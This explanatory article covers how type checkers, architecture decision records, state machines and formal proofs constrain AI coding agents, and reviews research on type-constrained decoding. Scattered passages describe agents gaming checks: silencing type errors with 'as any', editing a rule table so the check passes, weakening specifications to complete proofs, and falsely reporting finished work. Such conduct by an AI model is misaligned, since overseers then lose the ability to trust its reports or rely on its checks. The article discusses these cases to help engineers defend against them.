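# Type systems, architecture decision records and state machines as constraints on AI coding agents

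## What types, decision records, state machines and specifications constrain

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it judges a programming task done. Such agents now write much of the code that people used to write, and the engineers who supervise them have turned to techniques that predate the agents by years or decades to rule out mistakes. A type checker rejects operations on the wrong kind of value. An architecture decision record explains why a team chose one design over another. A state machine lists the transitions a program may make between states, and a formal specification defines, in a language with exact meaning, what the program must do. These techniques rule out different errors, and only some of them can stop an agent that ignores them.

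### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions the model requests. Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and it may take hundreds of tool calls to get there.

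The tools can be very simple. The test rig in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) had five: write a file, read a file, list files, run a command, and declare the work done. Anthropic's guide to its agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. A checking program influences the model through this loop. Its error message becomes part of the next prompt, so the model can respond to it in the next edit.

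Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call. When a conversation nears this limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A new session starts without any of the old conversation, so an engineer's earlier explanations carry over only if the engineer or the agent wrote them into a file that the harness loads.

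### Rules as text

Such notes usually go in a context file, with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent loads at the start of each session. AGENTS.md is an open format that more than 60,000 open-source projects use, and its maintainers describe it as "a README for agents". It is plain text with no required fields, and typical entries give the command that runs the tests or the preferred style of quotation marks. Anthropic recommends keeping context files under 200 lines, because models follow longer files less reliably. It also recommends rules concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly". If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either.

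Architecture decision records (ADRs) are older, and Michael Nygard designed them for human readers. His *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011) argues that newcomers who don't know the reasons for a puzzling past decision can only accept it blindly or reverse it blindly. Nygard proposed writing a numbered file of a page or two for each significant decision and keeping it in the same repository as the code. After a title, the file describes the context (the pressures on the decision, in neutral language), the decision itself in sentences that begin "We will", its status, and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. The status starts as "proposed" and becomes "accepted" once the team agrees. If the team later changes its mind, it keeps the old record, marks it "superseded" and adds a reference to the replacement. Martin Fowler's *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) keeps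 this format and adds a list of the serious alternatives, with their pros and cons.

A small example shows what each technique can do. Canedo asked agents to build a task tracker, with users, projects, comments and tasks, under six hard rules. One of them is that a task may only move forward, from todo to in-progress to done. As an ADR in Nygard's format, the rule might read like this:

> ADR 4: Forward-only task status
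>
> Context: Weekly reports count finished tasks. When people reopen a task, the counts for past weeks change.
>
> Decision: We will let a task move only from todo to in-progress, and from in-progress to done.
>
> Status: Accepted.
>
> Consequences: Past reports stay stable. Anyone who closes a task by mistake must create a new one.

On its own, this record can't detect violations. It can only make them less likely, and only if its text is in the prompt before the agent writes code. But it is the only version of the rule that gives the reason, so an agent asked to add a "reopen" button could learn from it that the button was left out on purpose.

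In the blog post *The ADR Your Agent Never Read*, Pan points out that a folder of records has no effect if the agent never opens it. Pan suggests putting a pointer to the records in the context file, along with one-line summaries of the decisions that agents most often reopen, and adding comments beside any deliberately odd code. Stale records are also a hazard. A person who finds that an old record conflicts with the code will usually trust the code, but an agent, Pan argues, may "correct" new code to match the abandoned decision.

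### The rule as types

Dynamically typed languages, such as JavaScript and Python, check that values are of the right kind as the program runs, so a mistake surfaces only when execution reaches the faulty line. A static type checker reads the code and rejects such mistakes before it runs. Gradual typing lets programmers add static types to part of a program and leave the rest alone. TypeScript does this for JavaScript and mypy for Python, and Strange Loop's *Typing the Untyped*, the summary of a conference talk, lists similar systems for Ruby and PHP. According to O'Reilly's *Unsoundness and the any Type*, gradual typing is attractive because a team can convert an existing JavaScript codebase bit by bit.

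How much of a rule the checker can apply depends on how much of it the programmer has put into the types. One of Canedo's specifications for the tracker consists largely of TypeScript declarations, among them this one:

```ts
changeStatus(taskId: string, newStatus: TaskStatus): Task
```

If `TaskStatus` admits only the three permitted words, the checker rejects a call with "finished" or with a misspelling. It accepts a call that sends a finished task back to todo, because the task's current status appears nowhere in the declaration. A stricter design gives each status a type of its own:

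```ts
type Todo       = { id: string; status: "todo" };
type InProgress = { id: string; status: "in-progress" };
type Done       = { id: string; status: "done" };

function start(task: Todo): InProgress {
  return { ...task, status: "in-progress" };
}
function finish(task: InProgress): Done {
  return { ...task, status: "done" };
}
```

Now `finish` accepts only a task in progress. If an agent passes it a `Todo`, the compiler reports an error at that line before the program runs, and the agent can read the message on its next pass through the loop. Constrained decoding, which blocks rule-breaking tokens as the model writes, moves some checks even earlier. No function accepts a `Done` task, so there is no function for reopening one.

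This guarantee has gaps, though. An agent can skip `finish` and write out a new object with the task's id and the status "done". Programmers can prevent this by restricting which code can construct tasks, but that takes more code. Old values also stay usable. After a task has passed through `start` and `finish`, the variable that held the original still has the type `Todo`, so calling `start` on it again returns an in-progress copy of a finished task. If the program saves that copy, the task moves backwards without a compile error. TypeScript's *Soundness* explains that the language aims to remove types from the program that runs. The types therefore can't catch a task that arrives from a database with the wrong status.

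### The rule as a transition table

A state machine is a finite set of states with a list of the permitted moves between them. For the tracker it fits in a few lines, which the program consults whenever someone tries to move a task:

```ts
const allowed: Record<TaskStatus, TaskStatus[]> = {
  "todo":        ["in-progress"],
  "in-progress": ["done"],
  "done":        [],
};

function changeStatus(task: { status: TaskStatus }, next: TaskStatus) {
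  if (!allowed[task.status].includes(next)) {
    throw new Error(`Illegal move: ${task.status} to ${next}`);
  }
  task.status = next;
}
```

Three statuses make nine ordered pairs, and the table permits two of them. The check uses the task's actual status at the moment of the change, so it works equally well on a task from a database, a web form or another part of the program. But it catches errors only when the program runs. If no test tries to reopen a finished task, the first person to see the error may be a user. The check also covers only code that goes through `changeStatus`, so an agent can bypass it by adding a "close all" button that sets `task.status = "done"` directly.

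### The rule as an invariant

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state a program can reach. It is a kind of safety property, which Lambda Land (2022), a blog on programming languages, defines as a guarantee that "something bad does not occur". The forward-only rule needs some rewording to fit, because a snapshot of a task at todo does not reveal whether the task was done an hour earlier. Suppose, then, that the tracker keeps a history *h(t)* for each task *t*, the list of its statuses in order. The invariant is:

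> For every task *t*, *h(t)* is ⟨todo⟩, ⟨todo, in-progress⟩ or ⟨todo, in-progress, done⟩.

A short induction shows that the transition table preserves the invariant. A new task has the history ⟨todo⟩, which is on the list. The table then permits only a move to in-progress, which gives the second history, and then only a move to done, which gives the third. It permits no moves after that. The invariant therefore holds after any number of calls, provided that `changeStatus` is the only code that writes a status and that it records each move. The "close all" button violates this assumption, so the proof fails for any program that contains it. The invariant's main advantage over the table is that it covers every route to a bad state, including routes nobody thought of when writing the check.

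A team can test an invariant on live data after each change. It can also use a model checker, which searches the reachable states of a design, or a proof checker, which verifies an argument like the one above line by line. But a proof about a design applies to the running program only if the code matches the design.

An invariant only forbids things, so a tracker that refuses every move satisfies this one. A formal specification can also define what each operation must achieve. For example, it can require `changeStatus` to succeed exactly when the table lists the move, and then to append the new status to the history.

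These constraints do not stop the wrong person from moving the task. If a colleague marks someone else's work as done, the code still compiles, and the move follows the ADR, appears in the table and preserves the invariant. None of Canedo's six rules covers this, and the `changeStatus` declaration does not include the identity of the person making the move. A specification could say that only the assignee may mark a task as done, but someone has to think of that rule first. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) argues more generally that no check can establish correctness if the human never clearly specified what they wanted.

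### Advisory and enforced constraints

An advisory constraint is a rule in the agent's prompt that nothing stops the agent from breaking. An enforced constraint is a rule that a program outside the model checks, rejecting work that breaks it. Anthropic's own context files are advisory, since it says Claude treats them as "context, not enforced configuration". For enforcement, Anthropic offers hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. In one of its examples, a script runs before every file edit and checks the file's path against a list of protected files. If the path matches, the harness cancels the edit and passes the script's explanation to the model, which can then try something else.

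Whether a constraint is advisory or enforced doesn't depend on whether it is written as prose or code. The sample AGENTS.md file includes a request that agents fix any type errors before they finish, but an agent can ignore it. By default, TypeScript's compiler even produces a runnable program from code with type errors. Type checking becomes an enforced constraint once a server blocks merges of code that fails it. A prose rule can become enforced too. Canedo's tracker has a rule that the file for one service must not import the file for another, and a short script can check this by reading the import lines.

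Enforcement also has gaps. Anthropic notes that a hook covering only the editing tools misses files that the agent changes through a shell command. An agent that is allowed to edit any file can also edit the rule itself. If it adds "todo" to the last row of the transition table, reopening becomes legal and the check passes.

### How a checker errs

A checker can err by rejecting a good program or by accepting a bad one. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland define soundness and completeness in terms of a property *R*, such as "has no run-time failures", and the checker's verdict *S(P)* on program *P*. The checker is sound if, for every program, *S(P)* = true implies that *P* has *R*. It is complete if *S(P)* = true for every program that has *R*. A checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, so neither property is much use alone. Rice's theorem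 rules out having both, because no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of program behaviour for all programs. According to further University of Maryland slides, practical tools accept false alarms, missed errors or both, since a checker that never finishes is confusing to use.

The tracker can show both. Suppose the program keeps a list that only ever contains tasks in progress but is declared as a list of tasks in any status. Calling `finish` on the first item would never go wrong, but the checker rejects it. This is incompleteness, and the agent has to add a check or rewrite the code. The stale `Todo` from earlier, which compiles and sends a finished task backwards, is the opposite error, because the checker accepts a program that is bad by the forward-only rule.

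TypeScript's type system is deliberately unsound, so code that passes the type checker can still have type errors at runtime. The TypeScript team lists a sound or "provably correct" type system as a non-goal and says it aims instead for a balance between correctness and productivity.

Part of that balance is the escape hatch, a language feature that switches off a check in one place in the code. The best known in TypeScript is the type `any`. The official example in TypeScript's *Any* parses an empty piece of data and then reads a field inside a field of it; the code compiles but crashes when it runs. Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, has `sorry`, which stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet. Such features have legitimate uses, especially during a gradual conversion, but they also let an agent clear an error message without fixing the error. Instead of repairing the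 call to `finish`, the agent can write `finish(task as any)`, which the compiler also accepts.

A team can ban `any` with a linter, a program that flags forbidden patterns, and use a hook to protect the linter's settings from edits. TypeScript also has a stricter alternative for data from outside the program, `unknown`. If the tracker reads a saved task as `unknown`, the code will not compile until the programmer either checks the status or overrides the type by hand.

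## Arguments for and against stronger constraints on code written by agents

None of these techniques is new, and most programmers did without the stricter ones because they seemed to take more effort than they saved. The case for using them more rests on four claims about coding agents: they can act on a checker's errors by themselves, they do the tedious work that checks require, they write more code than people can read, and they start each session without the reasons behind earlier decisions. These claims are largely independent, so a team could accept the last one and start writing decision records without having any interest in types.

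### Errors an agent can act on

The PyCon DE talk *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, by an engineer who builds Python type checkers at Meta, gives the example of an agent asked to add an argument to a function that the program calls in 47 places. The agent reports that it has updated every call, but it has missed one. A type checker reports the missed call and its location, whereas a test would find it only by running that line.

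Linters are faster than type checkers but catch fewer errors, while tests catch more but can take minutes. The Meta engineer argues that type checking suits agents because it is quick enough to run after every edit and its errors are concrete enough to fix. Edward Yang, in *Use Static Types*, also recommends showing the agent type errors after each change, because during a large rewrite they show which other files need updating. Yang adds that Python and JavaScript teams must set their gradual type checkers to strict, since the default settings are too permissive.

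The type checker also has to run. The Meta engineer found that Claude rarely used an instruction file describing the checker until the project's main context file also required the code to pass the check. A hook can run the checker whenever the agent tries to finish, so the agent doesn't decide whether to run it.

GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* calls types a safety net for code you didn't write yourself. Its author, Cassidy Williams, cites a 2025 academic study in which 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code were type-check failures, and invites readers to imagine their projects without 94% of their failures. That overstates the finding, because the 94% covers only errors that stopped code from compiling. It doesn't measure how many programs compile and then do the wrong thing.

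In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Yusuke Endoh argues that type errors are among the easiest bugs to detect and fix. Endoh has benchmarked an agent across languages, but also helps maintain Ruby and acknowledges that bias. In Endoh's view, an agent careless enough to make many type errors would make logic errors at a similar rate, and most of those would pass the type checker. For example, a task tracker's "close all" button could mark tasks as done that nobody has started, even though every value in the code has the right type.

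One reply is to put more of the logic into the types, as the separate `Todo` and `Done` types did. Mark Seemann leans towards this view in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (ploeh, 2026), favouring expressive type systems with warnings treated as errors, so that code won't compile if it omits one of a type's possible cases. The post's example is Idris, which has very powerful types but is read by very few people. Seemann doesn't expect it to become the standard language for AI.

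Armin Ronacher (2025), in *In Support Of Shitty Types*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from working with agents. Ronacher likes elaborate type systems, but the agents couldn't make sense of them. Given the type declarations of TanStack Router, a TypeScript library with complicated types, they guessed, sometimes badly, and then responded to the type errors with edits that didn't help. Python was worse in one respect, because its type checkers disagree about the rules and the models struggled with errors from any checker except mypy. Go worked much better. A Go type satisfies an interface by having the right methods, which leaves little for a model to misread. Ronacher had already recommended Go for new backend projects, partly for this reason, in *Agentic Coding Recommendations*.

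Ronacher (2026), in *A Language For Agents*, doubts the value of an error message that the model can't interpret, but does not object to enforcement. Ronacher counts enforcement among Go's strengths and complains that an agent can often run TypeScript code despite its type errors and wrongly conclude that the work is finished.

An experiment could test these views by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without feedback from a type checker. If Yang and GitHub are right, functional correctness (the share of programs that pass their tests) should rise with the feedback. If Endoh is right, compile errors would fall but functional correctness would barely change. If Ronacher is right, the result would depend on the language, and agents working with elaborate types would spend many rounds on repairs that fail.

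### The price of types and proofs

Simon Willison (2026) resisted type annotations for most of a career of more than 25 years because writing them slowed down experimentation. Now that an agent can write them, Willison finds their benefits much more attractive. In 2010 Willison argued that a strong test suite protects against bugs far better than static typing, a remark still listed in *12 posts tagged "static-typing"*. Willison doesn't say in the newer post whether that comparison was wrong.

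Yang applies the same argument to choosing a language, saying that a team has less reason to prefer one for quick prototyping if the agent writes the boilerplate. Ronacher extends the argument to language design. Many modern languages let programmers leave types out because writing them is laborious, but the reader has to work them out. Now that code takes less effort to write and there is more of it to review, Ronacher would accept longer code in exchange for less ambiguity.

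Proofs used to take far more work than weaker constraints. Martin Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. As of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, a proof language. That is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of C. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

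Kleppmann's economic argument fits in one inequality. Let *B* be the expected cost of the bugs that a proof would rule out, *S* the cost of writing the formal specification and *P* the cost of the proof. Verification pays when

> *B* > *S* + *P*

For most software, *P* alone exceeded *B*. The gap was even larger for developers, because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If agents push *P* towards zero, the condition becomes *B* > *S*, which many more programs meet. The specification is then the main expense. Kleppmann expects this but argues that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

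*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) offers a way to lower *S* as well. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. For example, a search that looks at every record in turn can specify a search that uses an index. The agent writes the fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer. De Moura created Lean and so has an interest in its adoption, but the method doesn't depend on Lean.

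Critics point out that checks still use tokens and make the user wait. In Ronacher's tests, adding a type check to the agent's loop made performance worse. The agent got its code running first, discovered the type errors late, and then filled its context window with attempts to fix them. Checking after every edit used even more context. Ronacher and the Meta engineer both found that agents work better with plain-text errors from the command line than with errors from a language server, the background program that analyses code in an editor as someone types. The engineer says a language server uses more tokens and may send its errors in instalments, so the agent can't tell when the list is complete.

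Endoh is most concerned about waiting time, because someone who gives an agent one small request after another loses focus if each takes 60 seconds instead of 30. Endoh grants that the difference would stop mattering if both times fell to around a second, and that static typing may be worthwhile in larger programs.

Proofs have another drawback, which using agents to write them doesn't obviously remove. Alperen Keles, who is sympathetic to AI-assisted verification but doubts its grander promises, observes that when an agent fails to find a proof, the theorem may be false or the agent may not have looked in the right place. The agent could spend days on a theorem that has no proof, whereas random testing can show that the theorem is false by finding a counterexample. Keles also notes that programs designed to be easy to reason about tend to run slowly, and that nobody has a good mathematical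 model of some properties, such as speed on a particular processor. Keles prefers to keep two versions of a system, a simple one with a proof and a fast one for production, and to run both on the same random inputs to see whether they ever differ. Because this comparison relies on testing, it can miss differences between the two versions.

A fair accounting would include the tokens, waiting time and human hours spent on each finished task, including the time people spend fixing bugs later. Willison's argument holds for types only if this total stays level or falls. The prediction about proofs is stronger. Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that a specialist still had to guide the process, but that full automation within a few years was easy to imagine. If that happens, teams without proof experts should be able to verify ordinary software with a small fraction of half a person-day of work per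 line.

### Code that nobody reads

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that banned itself from writing code by hand. In five months, three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes), or 3.5 per engineer per day, and the repository grew to around a million lines. To review all of that code, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day on average. The team made human review optional and had agents review most of one another's work.

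The team relied on enforced constraints. Within each part of the product, code may depend on other code in only one direction, through fixed layers from data types to the user interface. Custom linters reject violations, and their error messages include repair instructions. Lopopolo says teams usually postpone such rigid architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. Yet the team let few checks block a merge, reasoning that agents make mistakes easy to fix, while waiting holds up too much work. Following these rules keeps a codebase consistent, but it doesn't show that the product does what its users need.

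De Moura wants to rely on machine checks much more than that, because people stop reading carefully once generated code is right most of the time. Careful reading was never a strong defence either. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of code review. Tests can also fail, because a model pushed to pass a fixed set of them can fit its code to those cases, and an attacker who knows the tests can plant a bug that they miss. A proof covers every input, and the reader has to trust only Lean's kernel, the few thousand lines of code that check each step. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura adds that users can export a Lean proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have themselves been verified.

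Kleppmann likewise argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the agent tries again. He suggests that people would eventually read generated code as rarely as they now read the machine code a compiler produces.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives a reason to distrust the comparison between language models and compilers. A compiler faithfully translates the program it receives, whereas language models are nondeterministic by design. Kleppmann can answer this objection, because the proof checker is deterministic even if the model isn't. But the comparison still fails because a compiler starts from a complete program, while a specification is usually partial and the agent decides everything it leaves open.

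De Moura gives the example of an agent that rewrites an encryption library. The new version passes every test, but one branch in the code depends on the secret key, so an attacker can learn about the key by measuring how long operations take. Trying to prove that the running time never depends on the key would expose the fault, but only if somebody asked for that proof. Trail of Bits notes that until recently programmers had no good way to make a compiler preserve constant running time, so even a proof about the source code might not have held for the compiled program. De Moura accepts that such properties need specialised tools that can reason about timing and memory.

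Someone has to write the specification and check it. Keles points out that most programs have no specification, and that no machine can confirm that a formal statement matches what someone meant in English. Ben Congdon, who otherwise agrees with Kleppmann, worries that too few people know enough to find the holes in an AI-drafted specification. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all, rejects the idea that specifications are simpler than the programs they describe. Marc Brooker (2026) replies that nobody has to write the whole specification in advance. A team can extend it as the software grows, and its people remain responsible for resolving conflicting requirements.

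Audits of verified software can test both positions. If de Moura and Kleppmann are right, auditors should find few bugs in the proved code and the rest in the unverified code around it. The critics would expect auditors to find valid proofs of the wrong statement, including cases where an agent weakened the specification until it could complete a proof.

### Reasons that the code leaves out

Version control records every change to a program but often not why someone made it. According to *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026), much of that reasoning, including the designs the team explored and rejected, now sits in transcripts of sessions with AI assistants and disappears when the terminal closes. Lopopolo writes that if a team agrees on a pattern in a chat thread, the agreement effectively does not exist for an agent that can see only the repository.

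A newly hired engineer has the same gap but can fill it by asking colleagues. Benjamin Cane (2026), in *Your coding agent is missing one thing*, notes that agents can't learn from hallway conversations or by shadowing a colleague, and proposes architecture decision records as the substitute. Cane prefers to keep them in Git beside the code, where colleagues review changes to them and agents can open them. Davidson, in *Coding agents love decision records*, argues that recording the intent makes an agent less likely to mistake an implementation detail for a fundamental rule. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, for example by taking the tracker's missing "reopen" button for an oversight.

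Agents can also write architecture decision records (ADRs). In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), software architects in a focus group said they used AI to generate ADRs but insisted on human judgment for the rationale. Their caution makes sense because an agent that has to reconstruct a reason from the code can produce a plausible guess, which later agents will take for the actual reason.

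The main objection to adding written rules is that they compete for an agent's attention. The software company Conduction loads its ADRs into every agent session, and its guide, *Writing ADRs for AI Agents*, caps them at 200 lines in total, or about 3,000 tokens. That is only 1.5% of a 200,000-token context window, but Conduction keeps them short because agents follow long documents less reliably, the same reason Anthropic gives for short context files. It moves nearly every rule that a tool can check from the ADRs into automatic gates. Lopopolo's team found that one big AGENTS.md crowded out the task, went stale and was hard to check for accuracy automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents, and it turns a rule into code when documentation isn't enough.

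Conduction goes further and says architecture decision records (ADRs) should state the rule and leave out the reason. This removes most of the purpose of Nygard's format. It also fits poorly with the company's own criterion of using ADRs only for rules where the agent needs to understand when and why they apply.

Davidson reports a failure that a longer rule file would not have prevented. An agent was building a new feature while an accepted ADR still required an outdated storage layer. The agent added another layer of code to make the feature technically comply, and did not point out the conflict. Davidson now uses AGENTS.md to instruct agents to treat accepted records as binding, but to stop and discuss any task that conflicts with one. The instructions also call for short records, because agents that are allowed to edit ADRs tend to add amendments explaining why the amendments exist.

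An experimenter could test these arguments with tasks in which an agent that saw only the code would probably choose the wrong design. If the memory argument is right, agents should respect a past decision more often when they have the record of it. They should also handle cases the rule doesn't mention better when the record gives the reason for the rule than when it gives only the rule. If attention is the limit, compliance should fall as the number of records grows. The experimenter could also include an obsolete record and count how many agents question it.

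### Whether stronger models need less help

In late 2022 a senior engineer predicted to Congdon that people would soon write mostly tests and specifications while AI wrote the implementation. Congdon found this convincing because agents seemed likely to need robust specifications to reach correct code by trial and error. Three years later, writing tests was among the first tasks Congdon felt comfortable delegating to AI. Congdon still wants formal specifications, but now to reason about how the parts of a large system fit together.

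Agents write nearly all of Peter Steinberger's code. In *just talk to it*, published under the name steipete, Steinberger sees the elaborate workflows that other people build around agents as a distraction from getting work done. This complaint is probably not aimed at types, since Steinberger's current project is an app of about 300,000 lines of TypeScript.

Better models weaken some of the four claims and strengthen others. An agent that never makes a type error gains nothing from a type checker's feedback. But a better agent also makes annotations and proofs easier to produce, and it writes more code that people won't read. De Moura fears that someone might tamper with a model to plant subtle flaws, a risk that applies to skilled models at least as much as to weak ones. He also wrote in February 2026 that newer and larger models were not producing significantly more secure code, though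 that could change with each new generation. As for memory, even a stronger model can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, although it might guess better or think to ask. Lopopolo says the OpenAI team doesn't know how its system will change as models improve.

Researchers can test whether a constraint will remain useful as models improve by applying it to weaker and stronger models on the same tasks. If the benefit shrinks with stronger models, the constraint was making up for a weakness that is going away. If the benefit persists, the constraint supplies something that skill can't replace, such as a missing fact or an independent reason to trust the result. The tasks must be hard enough that the strongest model fails some tests without the constraint. Otherwise, the experiment can measure the constraint's drawbacks for that model but can't show a benefit.

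## Experiments with type checking during and after code generation

A type checker can run while a model is writing a program or after the program is finished. Agents normally run it on finished code and read the error messages. Checking during generation is still mostly a research technique, but experiments on it give the most direct evidence of how much functional correctness depends on types.

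### How type-constrained decoding works

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and an ordinary program draws one token according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding checks the drawn token before adding it to the text. Earlier versions checked only syntax, and *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) extended the check to types for a subset of TypeScript.

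One of their examples is a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model has written this much:

```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` takes a string, but `num` is a number. Without constraints, the open model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, and the program failed to compile. With constraints, generation goes like this:

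1. The model proposes a token.
2. The checker adds the token to the unfinished program and works out whether any continuation could make the result a complete, well-typed program.
3. If one exists, the token stays. If none exists, the checker sets the token's probability to zero and draws another from the same distribution, without calling the model again.
4. The process repeats until the model proposes the end-of-text marker, which the checker accepts only after a complete, well-typed program.

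For the fragment above, a type check rules out three continuations that a syntax check lets through:

| Continuation | Syntax check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | nothing called `number` exists |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | a number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | `parseInt` needs a string |
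| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | the result is a string |

In symbols, let *L* be the set of well-typed programs. The checker keeps a token only if the text so far, *s*, belongs to the prefix language

> *L*ᵖ = { *s* : some *s′* exists such that *s* followed by *s′* is in *L* }

An ordinary compiler can't check code during generation because it checks whole programs and would reject almost every unfinished one. Mündler and colleagues wrote an incremental parser that keeps track of the names declared so far and their types. When the program has a value of one type and needs another, the parser searches for operations that would produce the needed type. For example, if the code has a number but `parseInt` needs a string, the parser finds that calling the number's `toString` member returns one. The search skips very complicated types so that it always finishes. As a result, the parser sometimes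 rejects a valid program, but it never accepts a token that makes a well-typed completion impossible.

### Many fewer compile errors, slightly more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with unit tests. This was the source of the figure in GitHub's blog post: without constraints, about 94% of the compile errors were type errors, and only 6% were syntax errors. That is why earlier constrained decoding achieved little. When the models wrote programs from a description, a perfect syntax check would have removed 9.0% of the compile errors on HumanEval and 4.8% on MBPP. Type constraints removed 74.8% and 56.0%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 75.3% and 52.1%, which match the averages of its results for each model.)

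Some of the corrected mistakes were conventions carried over from other languages. Gemma 2 2B, for example, called `split()` with no argument, which Python allows and TypeScript does not, and the checker steered it to `split(' ')`. Most of the remaining compile errors came from programs that the model never finished generating. In one, CodeLlama started to call `.sort` on a number. The checker blocked this, so the model called `.toString` instead and kept chaining calls onto the result until it ran out of time or tokens.

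Functional correctness rose much less than the compile rate. The average relative gain was 3.5% for programs written from a description and 5.0% for programs translated from Python. Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval.

The difference arises because most of the programs that failed the tests compiled but did the wrong thing. Of the 3,816 programs that the study's six models wrote for HumanEval without constraints, 292 (8%) failed to compile and about 43% failed the tests. Making every program with a compile error correct would have fixed fewer than one in five of the failures on HumanEval and about a quarter on MBPP. These results support Endoh's argument that most of a careless agent's errors would pass the type checker.

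The gain was larger when the models had to repair a program that didn't compile, with the error message in the prompt. On this task, the share of correct results rose by an average of 37% in relative terms. The constraints slowed generation by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, though the checker was an unoptimised Python prototype.

### A rerun that constrained every program

The prototype covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled when generated without constraints and regenerated only the others with constraints. With this procedure, functional correctness can't fall, because a program that doesn't compile already counts as wrong. It might also rise a little just because the failed programs got a second attempt. The study did not include a second attempt without constraints for comparison.

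Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program from the start. They used the same six models, three temperatures (which control how randomly the model picks tokens) and ten seeds per configuration, for roughly 100,000 programs in total. Functional correctness was lower with constraints in every configuration, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. At temperature 0.1, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 72.3% of HumanEval with constraints and 82.3% without.

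For that model, constraints lowered the share of programs that compiled from 98.1% to 90.9%. One reason is that constrained generation often reached the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, which almost never happened without constraints. For weaker models such as CodeLlama 34B, more programs compiled with constraints, but fewer passed the tests.

Biagiola and colleagues explain the result with three sets of programs:

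- *M* contains the programs that the model is reasonably likely to write.
- *T* contains the programs that people want, here all valid TypeScript.
- *C* contains the programs that the checker permits.

They define alignment as the share of all these programs that belong to all three sets:

> *A* = |*M* ∩ *C* ∩ *T*| / |*M* ∪ *C* ∪ *T*|

Constraints help by removing unwanted programs that the model might write. They do harm when a program is in *M* and *T* but not in *C*, that is, when the checker forbids a valid program that the model would have written. The prototype forbids many valid programs because it doesn't support imports, user-defined types or forward references (uses of a function before its definition). It could not have written the `Todo` and `Done` types from the earlier task tracker.

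A HumanEval exercise on palindromes shows what happens then. Without constraints, the model wrote a main function that calls `isPalindrome` and defined `isPalindrome` below it, which is ordinary, valid TypeScript. With constraints, the checker blocked the call because `isPalindrome` did not exist yet. The model had already written `is` and could only complete it to an existing name, so it wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for invalid numbers. It then defined a helper called `isN` and never used it. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution sent the model into a loop that lasted until the limit.

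A token-by-token checker has trouble with forward references because it can't determine whether the definition will come later. It would have to accept the call provisionally and go back if the definition never appeared.

### Why both results can be right

Mündler and colleagues applied constraints only to programs that would certainly have failed without them, whereas Biagiola and colleagues also applied them to programs that would have been fine.

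In the rerun, the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 4,770 HumanEval programs without constraints across all seeds and temperatures. Of these, 539 failed to compile, and another 982 compiled but broke the prototype's narrower rules. Constraining every program therefore puts 982 programs that compile at risk for the chance to fix 539 that don't. A team that compiles first and regenerates only the failures with constraints avoids this risk, but has to generate some programs twice.

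Biagiola and colleagues also tried to close the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores by fine-tuning (further training) two of the models with a reward for any program that the checker accepted. Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still short of the 82.0% that the fine-tuned model reached without constraints. For Gemma-2-2B the two scores became about equal, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. This smaller model seems to have learned to produce acceptable types at the expense of correct answers. The evaluation also included the exercises used for training, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

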